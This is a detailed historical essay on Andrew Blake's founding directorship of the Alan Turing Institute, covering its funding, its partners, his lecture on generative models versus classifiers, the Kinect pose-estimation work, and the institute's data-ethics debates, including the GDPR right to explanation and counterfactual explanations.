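# Andrew Blake as founding director of the Alan Turing Institute, 2015–2018

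## The founding of the institute, its money and its partners, 2013–2016

The Alan Turing Institute is the United Kingdom's national institute for data science, which combines statistics, mathematics and computer science to draw conclusions from large amounts of data. Five universities and a public funding body, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), founded it in 2015, with headquarters at the British Library in London. Its remit grew to include artificial intelligence in 2017. Andrew Blake became its first director in October 2015, later served as research director, and left in March 2018.

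Blake's field was computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with how machines interpret images. He studied mathematics and electrical sciences at Trinity College, Cambridge, spent a year at MIT, worked in the electronics industry, and finished a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh in 1983, according to the announcement of his appointment published by the University of Cambridge. Exeter College, Oxford's *Professor Andrew Blake FRS FREng* lists a junior post at Edinburgh in the 1980s and then a chair in engineering science at Oxford. In 1999 he joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge to found its Computer Vision Group, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute gets down to work*, and from 2010 he directed the whole laboratory. So by 2015 he had studied or taught at three of the five founding universities and had run an industrial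 laboratory for five years.

### From the letter to the launch

The proposal for a national institute came two years before Blake's appointment. *The Age of Algorithms*, a letter dated 7 June 2013 from the prime minister's science advisers, the Council for Science and Technology, made six recommendations. Five concerned skills, from recruiting trained computing teachers to creating master's and doctoral courses in data science. The sixth was that the government should work with universities and industry to create a national centre for research on algorithms and data science, for which the council suggested the name "Alan Turing Centre".

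The advisers thought Britain still lacked a partnership between industry, academia and the public sector for research on advanced computing and algorithms. Britain already had the Open Data Institute and the Connected Digital Economy Catapult to promote start-ups, and the Hartree Centre to put high-performance computing to practical use. The new centre was to do this research, give policy makers technically informed advice on the wider implications of algorithms, train senior people from business and the public services, and draw leading researchers to Britain. In their letter, the advisers proposed a public-private partnership but left the centre's cost, site and ownership open. They thanked four outside specialists, including Sir Alan Wilson, who later became the institute's chief executive.

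The Government Office for Science then prepared a plan and a budget bid, according to the UK government's *How expert advice inspired the national centre for data science* (2026). George Osborne, the chancellor, announced £42 million over five years for the institute in his Budget of 19 March 2014. The Royal Society (2014) noted that this was part of a £222 million science package, which included a larger sum, £106 million, for doctoral training centres. The case for the institute was largely economic. The UK government's *Plans for world class research centre in the UK* (2014) cited an estimate by the consultancy Centre for Economics and Business Research that big data could bring the economy £216 billion and 58,000 new jobs before 2017. BBC News' *Alan Turing Institute to be set up to research big data* (2014) reported that the think tank Policy Exchange liked the idea but thought the government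 should make more use of big data itself.

It was still unclear how the institute would run. According to TechRadar's *Government pouring millions into Turing-inspired big data research institute* (2014), its chief would report to the science minister, who was then David Willetts, and it might be housed in a new building or in spare university space. Ministers asked EPSRC to settle these details. The council invited universities to express interest in joining a consortium. Datafloq dates the call to July 2014, with a deadline in October.

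More than 20 universities had applied by 4 December 2014, when Osborne announced that the headquarters would be at the British Library. In *New Turing Institute at London’s Knowledge Quarter announced by Chancellor*, the UK government said that EPSRC had picked the site. The government also promised "spurs" in universities around the country, including "our great northern cities". This promise had a political point because many people had expected the institute to go to Manchester, where Turing did much of his most important work, as Griffin (2014) reported in *Alan Turing Institute to be housed in British Library, snubbing Manchester*. On 28 January 2015 Vince Cable, the business secretary, named the winners of the competition as Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, UCL and Warwick, none of which is in the north of England.

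The five universities and EPSRC signed a joint venture agreement on 30 March 2015. It took effect on 22 July, once the parties had met its conditions, and the institute treats that day as the start of its operations, according to Scientific Computing World's *The Alan Turing Institute signals progress for HPC* (2015).

EPSRC's *Annual Report 2015-16* (2016) dates the appointment of the chair, Howard Covington, to April 2015 and the formal launch by Jo Johnson, the science minister, to 11 November that year.

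Blake's appointment became public on 4 August 2015. He said he found the plan for "an independent institute with strategic links to commerce and industry" very compelling, and promised to "go all out to achieve" its research goals. Scientific Computing World described the post as a five-year appointment, which would have kept him there until 2020. He took it up in October, before all the staff had moved into the building. The British Library's *Annual Report and Accounts 2015/16* (2016) says that key members of the team were on site after the launch and that a larger group of research scientists was due in summer 2016. In the months between, the institute held workshops and issued its first call for fellows.

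### Who paid and who controlled

In law the institute is a charity and a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. MACC Hub's *The Alan Turing Institute* lists the five universities and EPSRC as the six founding members. Sir Adrian Smith, a later director, told the UK Parliament that the institute was "not a conventional public sector research establishment". Under the plan of March 2014, the chief would have reported to a minister, but there was now a board of trustees between them.

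Each university contributed £5 million and helped govern the institute. For example, John Aston, a professor in Cambridge's department of pure mathematics and mathematical statistics, represented Cambridge on the board. The universities also supplied researchers, so they both governed and staffed the institute. A review panel later called this arrangement a barrier to the institute's national role, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’*.

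EPSRC's position was stronger than any single university's. It channelled the government's £42 million, ran the competition, chose the site, announced the chair, and was a member of the joint venture. The institute was not a department of EPSRC, but EPSRC was the obvious place for a director to seek more public money.

Covington had been a founding shareholder and chief executive of New Star Asset Management, which grew in seven years to manage £20 billion, according to Hettrick (2015), in *Howard Covington announced as Chair of The Alan Turing Institute*. Johnson wanted his knowledge of business for the institute's next stages, and EPSRC's chief executive, Philip Nelson, expected him to make the most of its partnerships. As chair he led the board of trustees, which has final legal responsibility for a charity's money and direction. Blake's job as director was to lead the institute and build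 up its research. The August announcement did not say exactly how the two jobs were divided, and in practice they overlapped on partnerships, with Covington speaking for the institute on some deals and Blake on others.

### The opening budget

The government contributed £42 million (about 55 per cent), the universities £25 million (about a third) and a charity, the Lloyd's Register Foundation, £10 million (13 per cent), for a total of £77 million over about five years. Information Age's *How the Alan Turing Institute is leading research in data science* similarly gives a figure "in excess of £75 million".

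The £77 million averaged £15.4 million a year over five years, but the institute could not spend all of it on research. The government's share included £20 million of initial capital, according to Scientific Computing World's *EPSRC calls for partners to develop Alan Turing Institute*. The remaining £57 million came to £11.4 million a year, of which £2 million was the foundation's money for engineering. City A.M.'s *Investing in data science will secure London’s future as a global leader*, which set out the government's case on the day of the launch, said that the institute would eventually employ 200 people. With that many staff, £11.4 million a year would be £57,000 per person for salaries, computing and everything else. That is a small amount, so the institute would probably have needed further income to employ 200 people.

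In January 2015, Scientific Computing World's *Alan Turing institute gets five University partners* reported that people had already asked whether the government's £42 million was enough to make Britain a world leader in the field, and suggested that other funders could be key. It also raised the question of whether the institute would have its own computers or use its partners'. EPSRC was spending around £800 million a year on research and training. The government's contribution to the institute, £8.4 million a year, was equal to about one per cent of that.

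### The partners

The institute used "strategic partner" to mean an outside body with a long-term agreement to fund or share research. The agreements with the Lloyd's Register Foundation, GCHQ and Cray were all public before Blake started work, so they were more the work of the board and the founding members than his.

The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity set up in 2012 to pay for engineering research and education, announced a £10 million grant to the institute in December 2014, and the institute confirmed it in August 2015. In return, the foundation wanted a five-year programme in what it called data-centric engineering, which puts data at the front of the design process. Its chief executive, Richard Clegg, spoke of "a remarkable alignment" between the two bodies' interests. The Lloyd's Register Foundation (2016) described itself as a founding partner, though it was never one of the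 institute's six members. It made two other grants of the same size that year, to the National University of Singapore for work on the public understanding of risk and to the engineering firm Arup for work on infrastructure.

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, offered to cooperate with the institute but published no funding figure. In a statement of 5 August 2015, GCHQ (2015) said that it and the institute had agreed "in principle" to work together on training and on research into methods of data analysis that companies and open projects could also use. The agency's director, Robert Hannigan, expected that its researchers would work with the best people in the field and would share and develop their own techniques, which would help with the national cyber security strategy. The agreement grew into a defence and security partnership that also included the Ministry of Defence. The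 institute announced the partnership on 28 June 2017, according to Research Professional News' *Turing Institute announces defence and security partnership* (2017).

British mathematicians had been arguing about GCHQ since April 2014, when Tom Leinster, a mathematician at Edinburgh, opened the dispute after Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance. In *Should Mathematicians Cooperate with GCHQ?* (2014), Leinster accused the agency of tapping internet trunk cables and spying on charities and lawful activists, and its American partner, the National Security Agency, of putting a secret back door into a standard encryption algorithm. He concluded only that mathematicians could choose whether to cooperate. Two mathematicians with links to GCHQ, Richard Pinch and Malcolm MacCallum, wrote replies. Leinster answered in a second article, *Should mathematicians cooperate with GCHQ?*, that neither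 had disputed any specific fact or addressed the interception of everyone's communications, not just terrorists'.

A more practical defence of such money was that research funds have to come from somewhere. In *Sums for spooks*, Harris (2018) described how GCHQ set up the Heilbronn Institute in Bristol in 2005, and how that institute was helping to pay for a number theory seminar. One of Harris's colleagues compared mathematics to a kidney, whose output is pure whatever goes in. Harris accepted that nearly every source of funds was tainted in some way, but thought this gave mathematicians a duty to speak out when others put their work to destructive use.

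Neither writer was discussing the Turing Institute. Leinster's article came more than a year before its agreement with GCHQ, and Harris, writing in the month Blake left, did not mention it. The agreement's wording partly addresses Leinster's worry, because it stresses open and commercial methods and leaves out secret work. It could not settle the matter, because an intelligence agency can use openly developed methods as easily as anyone else, and Hannigan plainly hoped to use the results.

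Cray, the American supercomputer maker, became a partner through ARCHER, a machine at the University of Edinburgh in which EPSRC already had a stake. ARCHER was then the country's largest supercomputer for scientific research. Under the August 2015 agreement it would gain data analytics capabilities, and Cray would support the institute's research on it. Cray wanted to extend its centres of excellence from supercomputing into data analytics, and to design future systems with the people who would use them. The agreement later led to a dedicated machine for the institute, a Cray Urika-GX, which stood in Edinburgh, about 300 miles from the institute's headquarters. Data Center Dynamics' *The Alan Turing Institute gets a Cray Urika-GX system* credits the machine to a partnership of the institute, Cray and Intel.

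Intel was the first new partner after Blake's arrival. City A.M. dates the announcement to the day before the launch, and the University of Warwick published *The Alan Turing Institute and Intel to form Strategic Partnership* on 16 November 2015. Intel agreed to station a hardware architecture team at the institute, share the cost of research fellows and software engineers, and help train doctoral students. It wanted the institute's new algorithms to inform the design of its future microprocessors. Speaking for the institute, Blake recalled that Turing had been among the first people to build an electronic computer, and called the deal "a significant step" towards the institute's goal. It is harder to say how much of the deal was Blake's doing, since Covington had already mentioned talks with industrial firms in August.

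HSBC joined a year later, on 1 November 2016, as the first partner from finance. Over five years the bank would pay for data scientists at the institute to find better ways of analysing financial data, to help understand the British economy and its links to world markets, according to Finextra's *HSBC to fund research into economic data at Alan Turing Institute* (2016). Covington spoke for the institute this time, and Douglas Flint, HSBC's chairman, mentioned the effects of the gig economy and the factors that shape trade corridors as possible subjects. The bank gave no exact figure, but BigDATAwire's *Banker HSBC Joins UK Data Effort* (2016) called the effort "multimillion-pound".

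A bank that pays for research on the economy has an interest in the findings. Christine Foster and Rakshit Kapoor acknowledged this difficulty in a talk about the partnership at a conference run by O'Reilly, a technology publisher. Their summary lists challenges of such work, including the leadership needed to protect researchers' academic freedom and to keep the research aimed at the public good rather than commercial objectives.

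## The research agenda and Blake's 2016 lecture on machines that learn

The institute began to set its research agenda in September 2015, while Blake still worked at Microsoft, with a series of workshops to map the state of data science. According to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Workshop series kick-starts operations of new UK Data Science Institute* (2015), 17 were already scheduled up to late December, with more to come. The workshops were meant to bring mathematicians and statisticians together with computer scientists, and to start from practical problems that raised new theoretical questions.

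The subjects ranged widely. The University of Oxford's *Alan Turing Institute -- Scoping Workshop* (2015) was a two-day event in September on topological data analysis, which studies the shape of data sets. In late October, academics and speakers from Bell Labs and other outside laboratories met in Glasgow for the University of Strathclyde's *Data Science Methods and Tools for Urban Analytics* (2015). A summit in Cambridge on 16 November covered what small firms needed to get value from data, according to techUK's *The Experiences of UK SME on the Big Data Journey* (2015). The Oxford Internet Institute held a workshop on the ethics of data science two weeks later, and in January 2016 the Alan Turing Institute (2016) met physicists, chemists and astronomers at the Royal Society. Participants in another workshop, described in ICMS's *Improving the Data Analytics Process*, looked for the bottlenecks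 between raw data and usable knowledge and asked which of them existing software could not clear.

The same autumn, the institute invited expressions of interest in research fellowships from students finishing a doctorate and more experienced postdoctoral researchers. It recruited across all of data science and planned to have 200 researchers at the British Library. About a year later it had more than 150, though that figure does not separate full-time staff from academics who came for part of the week.

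The University of Edinburgh's 2016 profile *Andrew Blake* sets out the institute's mission in four parts. Three predate Blake's appointment and repeat aims from the Council for Science and Technology's 2013 letter: doing research, advising policy makers and attracting talent. The research was now placed where computer science, mathematics, statistics and systems engineering meet. The fourth part, letting researchers from industry and universities work together on practical applications, replaced the council's aim of training senior people. A shorter version of the mission, quoted in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Turing Institute*, promised "great leaps in data science research" and named no priorities.

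The best short list of the programmes that followed is in the institute's undated entry in the Charity Commission's register. The core areas listed there are data-centric engineering, high-performance computing, cyber-security, smart cities, health, the economy and data ethics. Four of the seven match the interests of partners: the Lloyd's Register Foundation in engineering, Cray and Intel in computing, GCHQ in security and HSBC in the economy. There had been workshops on both cities and ethics in autumn 2015. Only health has no obvious origin in the institute's first months. The Lloyd's Register Foundation was open about its influence, and said that one aim of its programme was to carry out the recommendations of its own review of big data.

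By about 2018 the institute was presenting this work as a set of national challenges. Its *University of Exeter Town Hall* slides include a 3D-printed bridge for a canal in Amsterdam. Researchers in the engineering programme planned to monitor the bridge through a "digital twin", a computer model that tracks how the real structure performs. In another project, funded by the defence and security programme, researchers investigated whether algorithms could help predict and manage conflict.

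None of these programmes clearly began with Blake. He may well have shaped them from inside, and he knew the main funder, EPSRC, whose board he had joined in 2012, but the workshops and most of the partners were in place before he was. In the Edinburgh profile, he said the institute "aims to break new boundaries in the design of algorithms for analysing data". Machines that learn using probability were recognisably his own interest. The University of Edinburgh's *School Whittaker Colloquium by Andrew Blake* (2016), the abstract for a talk that May, describes "probabilistic processing" as a core topic of data science and uses computer vision as the example. Nobody can program a machine to see directly, so it has to learn from data.

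### Two ways to learn

In 2016, Blake gave the Blackett Memorial Lecture, "Machines that learn: big data or explanatory models?", on how machines should learn, at the Methodist hall in Westminster. An unsigned write-up for operational researchers, *Blackett 2016* (2016), records his argument but is unreliable on details (its title calls him Alan Blake). In an earlier talk at a Microsoft summit, *Plenary 1*, Blake (2013) had already asked whether intelligent systems would depend more on theories and models or on "largely amorphous networks" that learn from ever more data.

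An empirical classifier maps inputs directly to labels. A face detector, for example, learns from many images that people have marked "face" or "no face" to estimate p(label | data), the probability of each label given the image, without any account of why faces look as they do.

A generative model starts from the other end. It describes how the data arise, through p(data | label), the probability that a face would produce this particular image. It combines this with p(label), the probability of a face before anyone has looked at the image. Bayes' rule then gives the answer:

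p(label | data) = p(data | label) × p(label) / p(data)

Here p(data) is the sum of p(data | label) × p(label) over all possible labels. Blake also called this approach "analysis by synthesis", because the machine analyses an image by working out what could have produced it.

Suppose a camera checks small windows of a picture for one pattern, a dark band (the eyes) above a lighter one (the cheeks). One window in 100 contains a face, and the pattern appears in 90 per cent of faces and 5 per cent of other windows. For a window with the pattern, the generative calculation gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for a face and 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 for anything else. The probability of a face is therefore 0.009 / 0.0585, or about 15 per cent. A classifier could reach the same figure by counting. Of 10,000 labelled windows, 585 would show the pattern, and 90 of those would be faces.

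The two models behave differently when conditions change. If someone points the camera at a crowd, where one window in ten contains a face, updating p(label) is enough to raise the generative model's estimate to 67 per cent, whereas the classifier's estimate stays at 15 per cent until someone retrains or corrects it.

This advantage depends on having a good description of faces, which is hard to produce. An image has a great many pixel values, and a face's appearance varies with lighting, angle, expression and hair. Learning what separates faces from other things is often much easier than modelling everything that affects how a face looks.

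### Films, faces and Kinect

Most of Blake's examples went against the generative approach. He used the $1 million prize that Netflix offered in 2006 for a better way of recommending films to illustrate the struggle between the two methods. The black-box method, which learns from masses of examples, clearly won on faces, and for years even cheap digital cameras had used it to help people frame a shot. The write-up calls this face recognition, but the camera only has to detect that a face is there, not identify whose it is. Blake also gave a live demonstration of image software of the kind in Microsoft Office that lifts one object out of a complicated picture.

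Kinect was the painful case, because Blake had backed the losing side. It was a depth camera that let people play games on Microsoft's Xbox console by moving their bodies. Kohli and Shotton (2016) recall in *Key Developments in Human Pose Estimation for Kinect* that the Xbox team rang the Cambridge laboratory for help in the summer of 2008. The team had a system that could follow a player's body from one frame to the next, but the player had to adopt a set pose first, and the system usually lost track after a few frames. The team wanted a system that needed no starting pose, treated each frame separately, and used only a fraction of the console's computing power.

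According to the write-up, Blake had "nailed his colours to the generative model mast", but the modelling was difficult. Then an unnamed "young tenacious researcher" showed that a classifier could do the job. *Real-Time Human Pose Recognition in Parts from Single Depth Images* presented the method in 2011. Jamie Shotton was the first of its eight authors, who also included Fitzgibbon, and Blake was the last.

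The paper turned a hard question, how a whole body is arranged in space, into many easy ones. The researchers divided the body into 31 parts, such as the left elbow or the upper right side of the head, and asked of each pixel separately which part it belonged to. A depth image records distance instead of colour, so clothing patterns and skin tone make no difference. To classify a pixel x, the system compares the depths at two nearby points:

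f(x) = d(x + u/d(x)) − d(x + v/d(x))

Here d(x) is the depth at x, and u and v are offsets that determine which pixels are read. Dividing each offset by the depth makes it smaller in the image when the person is further away, so that it covers the same distance on the body. A comparison with an upward offset might give a large value near the top of the head, where the offset pixel falls on the background, and a value near zero on the chest. Each comparison needs at most three pixel readings and five arithmetic operations.

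A single comparison provides very little information, so the system chains comparisons into decision trees. At each fork, it goes left or right depending on whether f(x) is below a threshold. Each path ends in a set of probabilities for the 31 parts. The system averages these over its trees (three in the standard set-up) to get P(c | I, x), the probability that pixel x of image I belongs to part c. It is a classifier that estimates this probability directly, without a model of the body.

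The training program chose the question at each fork of a tree by trying random offsets and thresholds on example images and keeping the pair that most reduced the uncertainty about which body part a pixel belonged to. Training three trees, each 20 levels deep, on a million images took about a day on a cluster with 1,000 processor cores. To locate the joints, the system found where the pixels labelled as each part clustered most densely in three dimensions, and moved that point a few centimetres back from the skin into the body. Labelling the pixels and locating the joints took less than five thousandths of a second per frame on the Xbox's graphics chip, which was at least ten times faster than earlier methods.

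Blake had used a forerunner of this technique while working for his supervisor's consultancy as a doctoral student in Edinburgh in the early 1980s. The consultancy analysed data from BP's oil operations with ID3, an early program for learning decision trees.

The training images make this less clearly a victory for black boxes, because they were rendered by computer rather than photographed and labelled by hand. Shotton and colleagues recorded about 500,000 frames of people driving, dancing, kicking and so on, and discarded near-duplicates until they had 100,000 distinct poses. They fitted the poses to 15 computer models of bodies, varied the height, weight, hair, clothing and camera position at random, and rendered the depth images that a real camera would have produced. They had described in detail how the data arise, as a generative model requires, and they used that description to train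 a classifier. Using it to produce images from bodies was much easier than working backwards from each new image during a game.

The finished product also brought back a body model in a final stage, which fitted a skeleton to the classifier's proposed joint positions using knowledge of how limbs connect and how people move over time. Kohli and Shotton describe a later method, the Vitruvian Manifold, that combined the two approaches more closely. The usual way of fitting a model of the body's surface to a depth image needs a good first guess and can take many rounds of adjustment. In the new method, decision forests predicted which point on the model each pixel came from, so one round was usually enough for an accurate fit. Kinect is therefore better evidence for Blake's conclusion that there are gains from combining the two approaches than for the simple story of his defeat.

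### What Blake thought classifiers lacked

Blake's first complaint in the lecture was that black-box classifiers made it difficult to show which variables and data had led to a model's output. People increasingly needed to show this, partly because of data protection law. He mentioned work that used generative models to explain how classifiers reached their predictions. Other researchers at the institute were soon working on explanations of automated decisions.

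The second was that a typical classifier needed a great many examples to learn one thing and just as many to learn the next, whereas a small child who has learned to recognise cars needs very few more to recognise lorries. This is a fair point about efficiency, but it does not show that the child has a generative model. She may be reusing what she has learned about wheels and windows, and a network could in principle do the same.

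Blake's position hardened slightly over the next year. In July 2017, by then research director, he gave a talk in Germany. Its abstract, MPI-IS's *Machines that learn to see and move* (2017), says that neural networks had quickly come to dominate AI but that in future AI "will need to revisit generative models". His reasons included robustness, precision, transparency and the cost of labelling data. His main example was self-driving cars, which have to cope with situations they have never met. Their developers also need simulators, which are themselves models of how the world produces what a camera sees. The abstract for his BCS *2017 Lovelace lecture* (2017) is more even-handed. It credits deep learning (training neural networks that have many layers) with major advances. It also reports "exciting progress" in combining the two approaches, and leaves open the possibility of a third way of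 learning that nobody had yet found.

Blake thought machine learning had a significant role in decision making, and *Computing* took the headline "Immensely powerful machine learning has potential to predict the future" from his view of the technology. No public statement by him from 2015–2018 on jobs or on catastrophic risk from AI has been found.

Blake still worried about opacity after he left the institute. The University of Cambridge's *Computer Vision* (2019), the abstract of a public lecture, points out that the signals in a neural network's middle layers are hard to interpret, and that small, deliberate changes to an image can often reverse the network's decision. He asked how far anyone could trust such a machine to diagnose disease or steer a car.

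### The argument after 2016

Large neural networks have since done far better than Blake expected. In April 2024 he told Vassilis Galanos, who was recording a history of AI for the University of Edinburgh (2024), that Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known champion of neural networks, had been "sidelined by most people including me for decades and decades". Blake had seen the approach as a crazy obsession. He said this was partly because Hinton thought intuitively, and more mathematical researchers such as Blake found him hard to follow without an interpreter.

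The point about examples has also weakened. Once trained, large language models can often do a new task from a handful of examples or a plain instruction, so a network no longer has to start again for each new thing it learns. The child still has the advantage overall, because these models need far more text in training than any child hears.

Language models also fit awkwardly into Blake's two categories. A language model is generative because it estimates how likely a piece of text is and can produce more of it. But its makers did not write down a set of causes that explain the text, as the makers of a body model do for a depth image. It is closer to the "amorphous" network of his 2013 talk, and it learned to generate text by training on more data, the route he had doubted.

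Blake drew a lesson for funders from Hinton's success. Most public money for research, he said, should go to good people to use as they like, because nobody can guess which ideas will matter, and governments should choose topics only selectively. The institute he had led only partly followed this approach, since several of its programmes closely matched what a partner wanted.

He made a much bigger claim in the same interview, that neuroscience had "completely failed to explain what intelligence is, and AI has completely succeeded". As an example of neuroscience's failure, he cited the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Biologists have its full wiring diagram but, he said, still cannot explain how it works. He argued that AI had succeeded because machines could now transcribe speech, translate, write essays and answer questions on almost anything.

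But the worm argument also applies to neural networks. Engineers can read every connection in a network they have trained, which is a more complete blueprint than any biologist has, and Blake had said in 2019 that the signals inside were hard to interpret. By the worm argument, then, having the full blueprint does not explain the network. Building a machine that answers questions does establish something important, that learning from data on a very large scale is enough to produce the ability, but it does not show how the machine does it or whether people do it the same way. A few minutes later Blake softened the claim, saying that AI had gone "a long way towards explaining" intelligence, which is easier to defend.

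## Data ethics: what Parliament asked for and what the institute did, 2016–2018

In 2016 the cross-party House of Commons Science and Technology Committee twice asked for a national ethics body at the institute: a Council of Data Ethics in February and a Commission on Artificial Intelligence in October. Neither was created there. The institute instead set up a small panel of academics, the Data Ethics Group, and in 2017 researchers affiliated with it published three papers that lawyers and computer scientists still argue about.

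### The Council of Data Ethics

The idea of a council came from the Royal Statistical Society, which proposed it to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into big data. The committee adopted it in *The big data dilemma*, published on 12 February 2016. The MPs were mainly concerned about the re-use of personal data. Researchers and companies often want to analyse records that people handed over years earlier for another purpose, and it can be hard to trace those people and ask for their consent again. Combining several anonymised data sets can also reveal who is in them.

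The European Union had just agreed its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The MPs thought the new law might let organisations re-use data, and even undo its anonymisation, by appealing to "legitimate interests" or the "public interest". They saw arguments on both sides but called the government's lack of a clear position unsatisfactory. They also cited care.data, a troubled scheme for bringing NHS patient records together, and warned that ministers had to avoid a second failure. The council was to work out how to balance privacy, anonymisation, security and public benefit. The MPs gave Britain's lead in big data as a reason for having a council, but no particular reason for putting it at the institute.

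Ministers replied in April, in a document that the committee printed under the same title, *The big data dilemma* (2016). They accepted the need for independent oversight and promised to "consider how a Council for Data Science Ethics should be established". They called the institute "well placed to play a leading role", but had not decided to put the council there. Holyrood's *UK Government agree to set up Council of Data Ethics* reported that the body was "expected to sit" within the institute. By October the MPs were writing that the government was already setting up the council at the institute, citing the paragraph in which ministers had promised only to consider how to establish it.

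No council followed, and in April 2017 the Royal Statistical Society was still telling the committee that a national, independent one would be helpful (*RSS evidence on the use of algorithms in decision making*, 2017).

### The Commission on Artificial Intelligence

The second request came in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, published on 12 October 2016. The MPs thought several problems needed continuous attention: checking that systems work as intended, making their decisions transparent, reducing bias, and settling questions of accountability, privacy and safety. Google DeepMind had an ethics board, the engineers' body IEEE had a project on autonomous systems, and a committee of the European Parliament was examining the law, but the MPs could not tell whether any of these groups learned from the others. They quoted Geoff Mulgan,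 head of the innovation foundation Nesta, who had written that "it's currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done".

Witnesses disagreed about how much to regulate AI. Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory pointed out that people trust airlines partly because the industry is highly regulated and investigates its accidents. The trade body techUK feared that early rules would stifle innovation. The MPs thought it too soon for rules across the whole sector, so they wanted the commission to examine the social, ethical and legal effects of AI, set out principles, advise the government on whether any regulation was needed, and run a wide public dialogue. Its members would include lawyers, philosophers and social scientists as well as computer scientists and engineers, along with people from industry, charities and the public.

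The institute answered within ten days. In a letter dated 21 October, its chief executive, Sir Alan Wilson, told the committee's new chair, Stephen Metcalfe, that if the recommendation went ahead, "we would very much welcome the opportunity to lead the creation of the Commission" (UK Parliament, *Letter from Alan Turing Institute on a ‘Commission on Artificial Intelligence’*, 2016). Tech Monitor treated this as a big step towards a national ethics board and did not mention the institute declining anything. But the offer depended on a decision by ministers.

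The government responded to the request for a permanent body on 16 January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. Ministers answered that the Royal Society and the British Academy were already working on the subject, according to a later committee's report on algorithms, published by the UK Parliament in May 2018. The two academies were conducting what the Royal Society (2016) called "a rapid review" of the governance of data and machine learning, and the institute was taking part. The review, published in June 2017, dealt with principles for managing data but, in the later committee's view, did not tackle algorithms more generally. The project the government had pointed to was therefore temporary and had a narrower subject than the permanent body requested.

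### The Data Ethics Group

The institute announced the members of its Data Ethics Group on 17 January 2017, the day after the government's response. The timing was probably a coincidence, because the institute had been preparing research on ethics for some time. A workshop at the institute to plan that research had already led to a paper by Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *What is data ethics?* (2016). Floridi and Taddeo divided the field into the ethics of data (how people generate, record and share it), of algorithms (how machines interpret it) and of practices (professional codes and responsible innovation). They also argued for one broad framework rather than piecemeal answers.

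Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, chaired the group. *Luciano Floridi to Chair Alan Turing Institute Data Ethics Group* (Floridi, 2017) lists the other five members: Jonathan Cave, an economist at Warwick; Jennifer Davis, a lawyer at Cambridge; Phyllis Illari, a philosopher at UCL; Charles Raab, a political scientist at Edinburgh; and Burkhard Schafer, a legal theorist at Edinburgh. All five founding universities therefore had a member, and nobody came from industry, a charity or the public. None of the six held a post in computer science, although Schafer's field was computational legal theory.

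The group's main jobs were to lead the institute's research on data ethics and to advise its other researchers on good practice. It was also meant to support public dialogue through workshops and events. It could advise a research team to change a project, but the announcement mentioned no power to stop one. It did not have to advise ministers or report to Parliament, whereas a national commission would have. With the Independent Digital Ethics Panel for Policing, it also wrote a report advising West Midlands Police on a planned system for predicting crime and warning about the harm that inaccurate predictions could do.

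Blake's part in this work is hard to find. Wilson wrote the letter to the committee, Floridi spoke for the new group, and the group's announcement did not name Blake. His name is not on any of the three papers from 2017, although he had complained about opaque classifiers in his lecture the year before. By July 2017 he was research director, so such work fell within his area, but there is no sign that he started it.

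### A right to an explanation?

The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as a refusal of credit. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, both then at Oxford, wrote that the regulation would create a "right to explanation", and many people repeated this. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). All three worked at the Oxford Internet Institute and were affiliated with the Turing.

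They distinguish an explanation of how a system works in general, which a company can give in advance, from an explanation of why it made a particular decision, which is possible only afterwards. Article 22 of the GDPR lists the safeguards a person must have against an automated decision: human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the result. The list does not include an explanation. Recital 71 does mention one, but it is part of the preamble, which guides courts and creates no rights by itself. An earlier draft from the European Parliament had included an explanation among the binding safeguards, but the negotiators left it out.

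Articles 13 to 15 do require companies to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". But under Articles 13 and 14, a company gives this information when it collects the data, before it has made any decision that it could explain. Article 15, which lets people ask for information later, uses the same words, so Wachter and her co-authors gave it the same meaning. On their reading, people had only a limited right to be informed about the system. They considered this a gap in the law and proposed ways to fill it.

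Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles made the main objection in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that information is meaningful only if it helps the recipient use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. For example, someone refused a loan would struggle to contest the refusal without knowing the reason for it.

European judges have since taken a view closer to that of Selbst and Powles. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that providing a complex formula was not enough. Wachter and her co-authors had acknowledged that courts might one day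 establish such a right. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a separate right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems.

Britain sets its own rules on automated decisions, and the 2025 judgment does not bind its courts. In May 2018 MPs urged the government to consider a legally enforceable right to explanation, Trendall (2018) reported in *Government must help citizens challenge algorithm decisions, MPs conclude*. Civil Service World covered the government's reply under the headline *Government snubs call for algorithms 'right to explanation'*. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the British limits on automated decisions, but organisations must still tell people about significant ones and let them contest the outcome.

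### The smallest change that would have helped

Wachter and Mittelstadt also considered what a useful explanation of an automated decision would look like, regardless of what the law required. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), written with the machine learning researcher Chris Russell, they proposed telling people the smallest change in their circumstances that would have produced a different decision. A person could use this to understand the decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and the company would not have to reveal how its model worked.

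To find this change, a computer searches for an alternative set of inputs x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, and y′ is the output that the person wanted. The first term is large when the altered data miss the target, and the second grows as they move away from the real person. The program raises the weight λ until the result is close enough to y′. To measure distance, the three authors recommended

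d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

which adds up the change in each input k after dividing it by that input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ on it. This makes pounds comparable with years or exam marks. It also tends to produce explanations that change only one or two things.

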